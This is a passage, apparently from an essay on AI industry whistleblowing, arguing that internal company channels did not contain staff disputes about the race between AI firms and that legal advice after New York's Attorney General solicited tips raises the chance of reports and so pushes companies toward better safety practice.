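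The year's events also gave little support to the argument that internal channels keep disputes inside companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two most developed published policies, yet the year's loudest criticism came from their staff. One reason may be that Coxon and the petitioners objected to a race between companies. A compliance team can order another week of tests but cannot make a competitor slow down, so staff had good reason to take that complaint to the public and the government.

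Legal advice to companies suggests that fear of reports can also improve their conduct. After New York's Attorney General asked AI workers for tips in September, Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* told companies to expect more whistleblowers and to consider finding and fixing problems in their safety and security practices before anyone complained. A company that follows this advice is responding to a higher p, the chance of a report, as the bargaining model predicts. Its lawyers will be more involved in safety work, which may make discussions more guarded, but they will also ask managers why a promised test did not happen.
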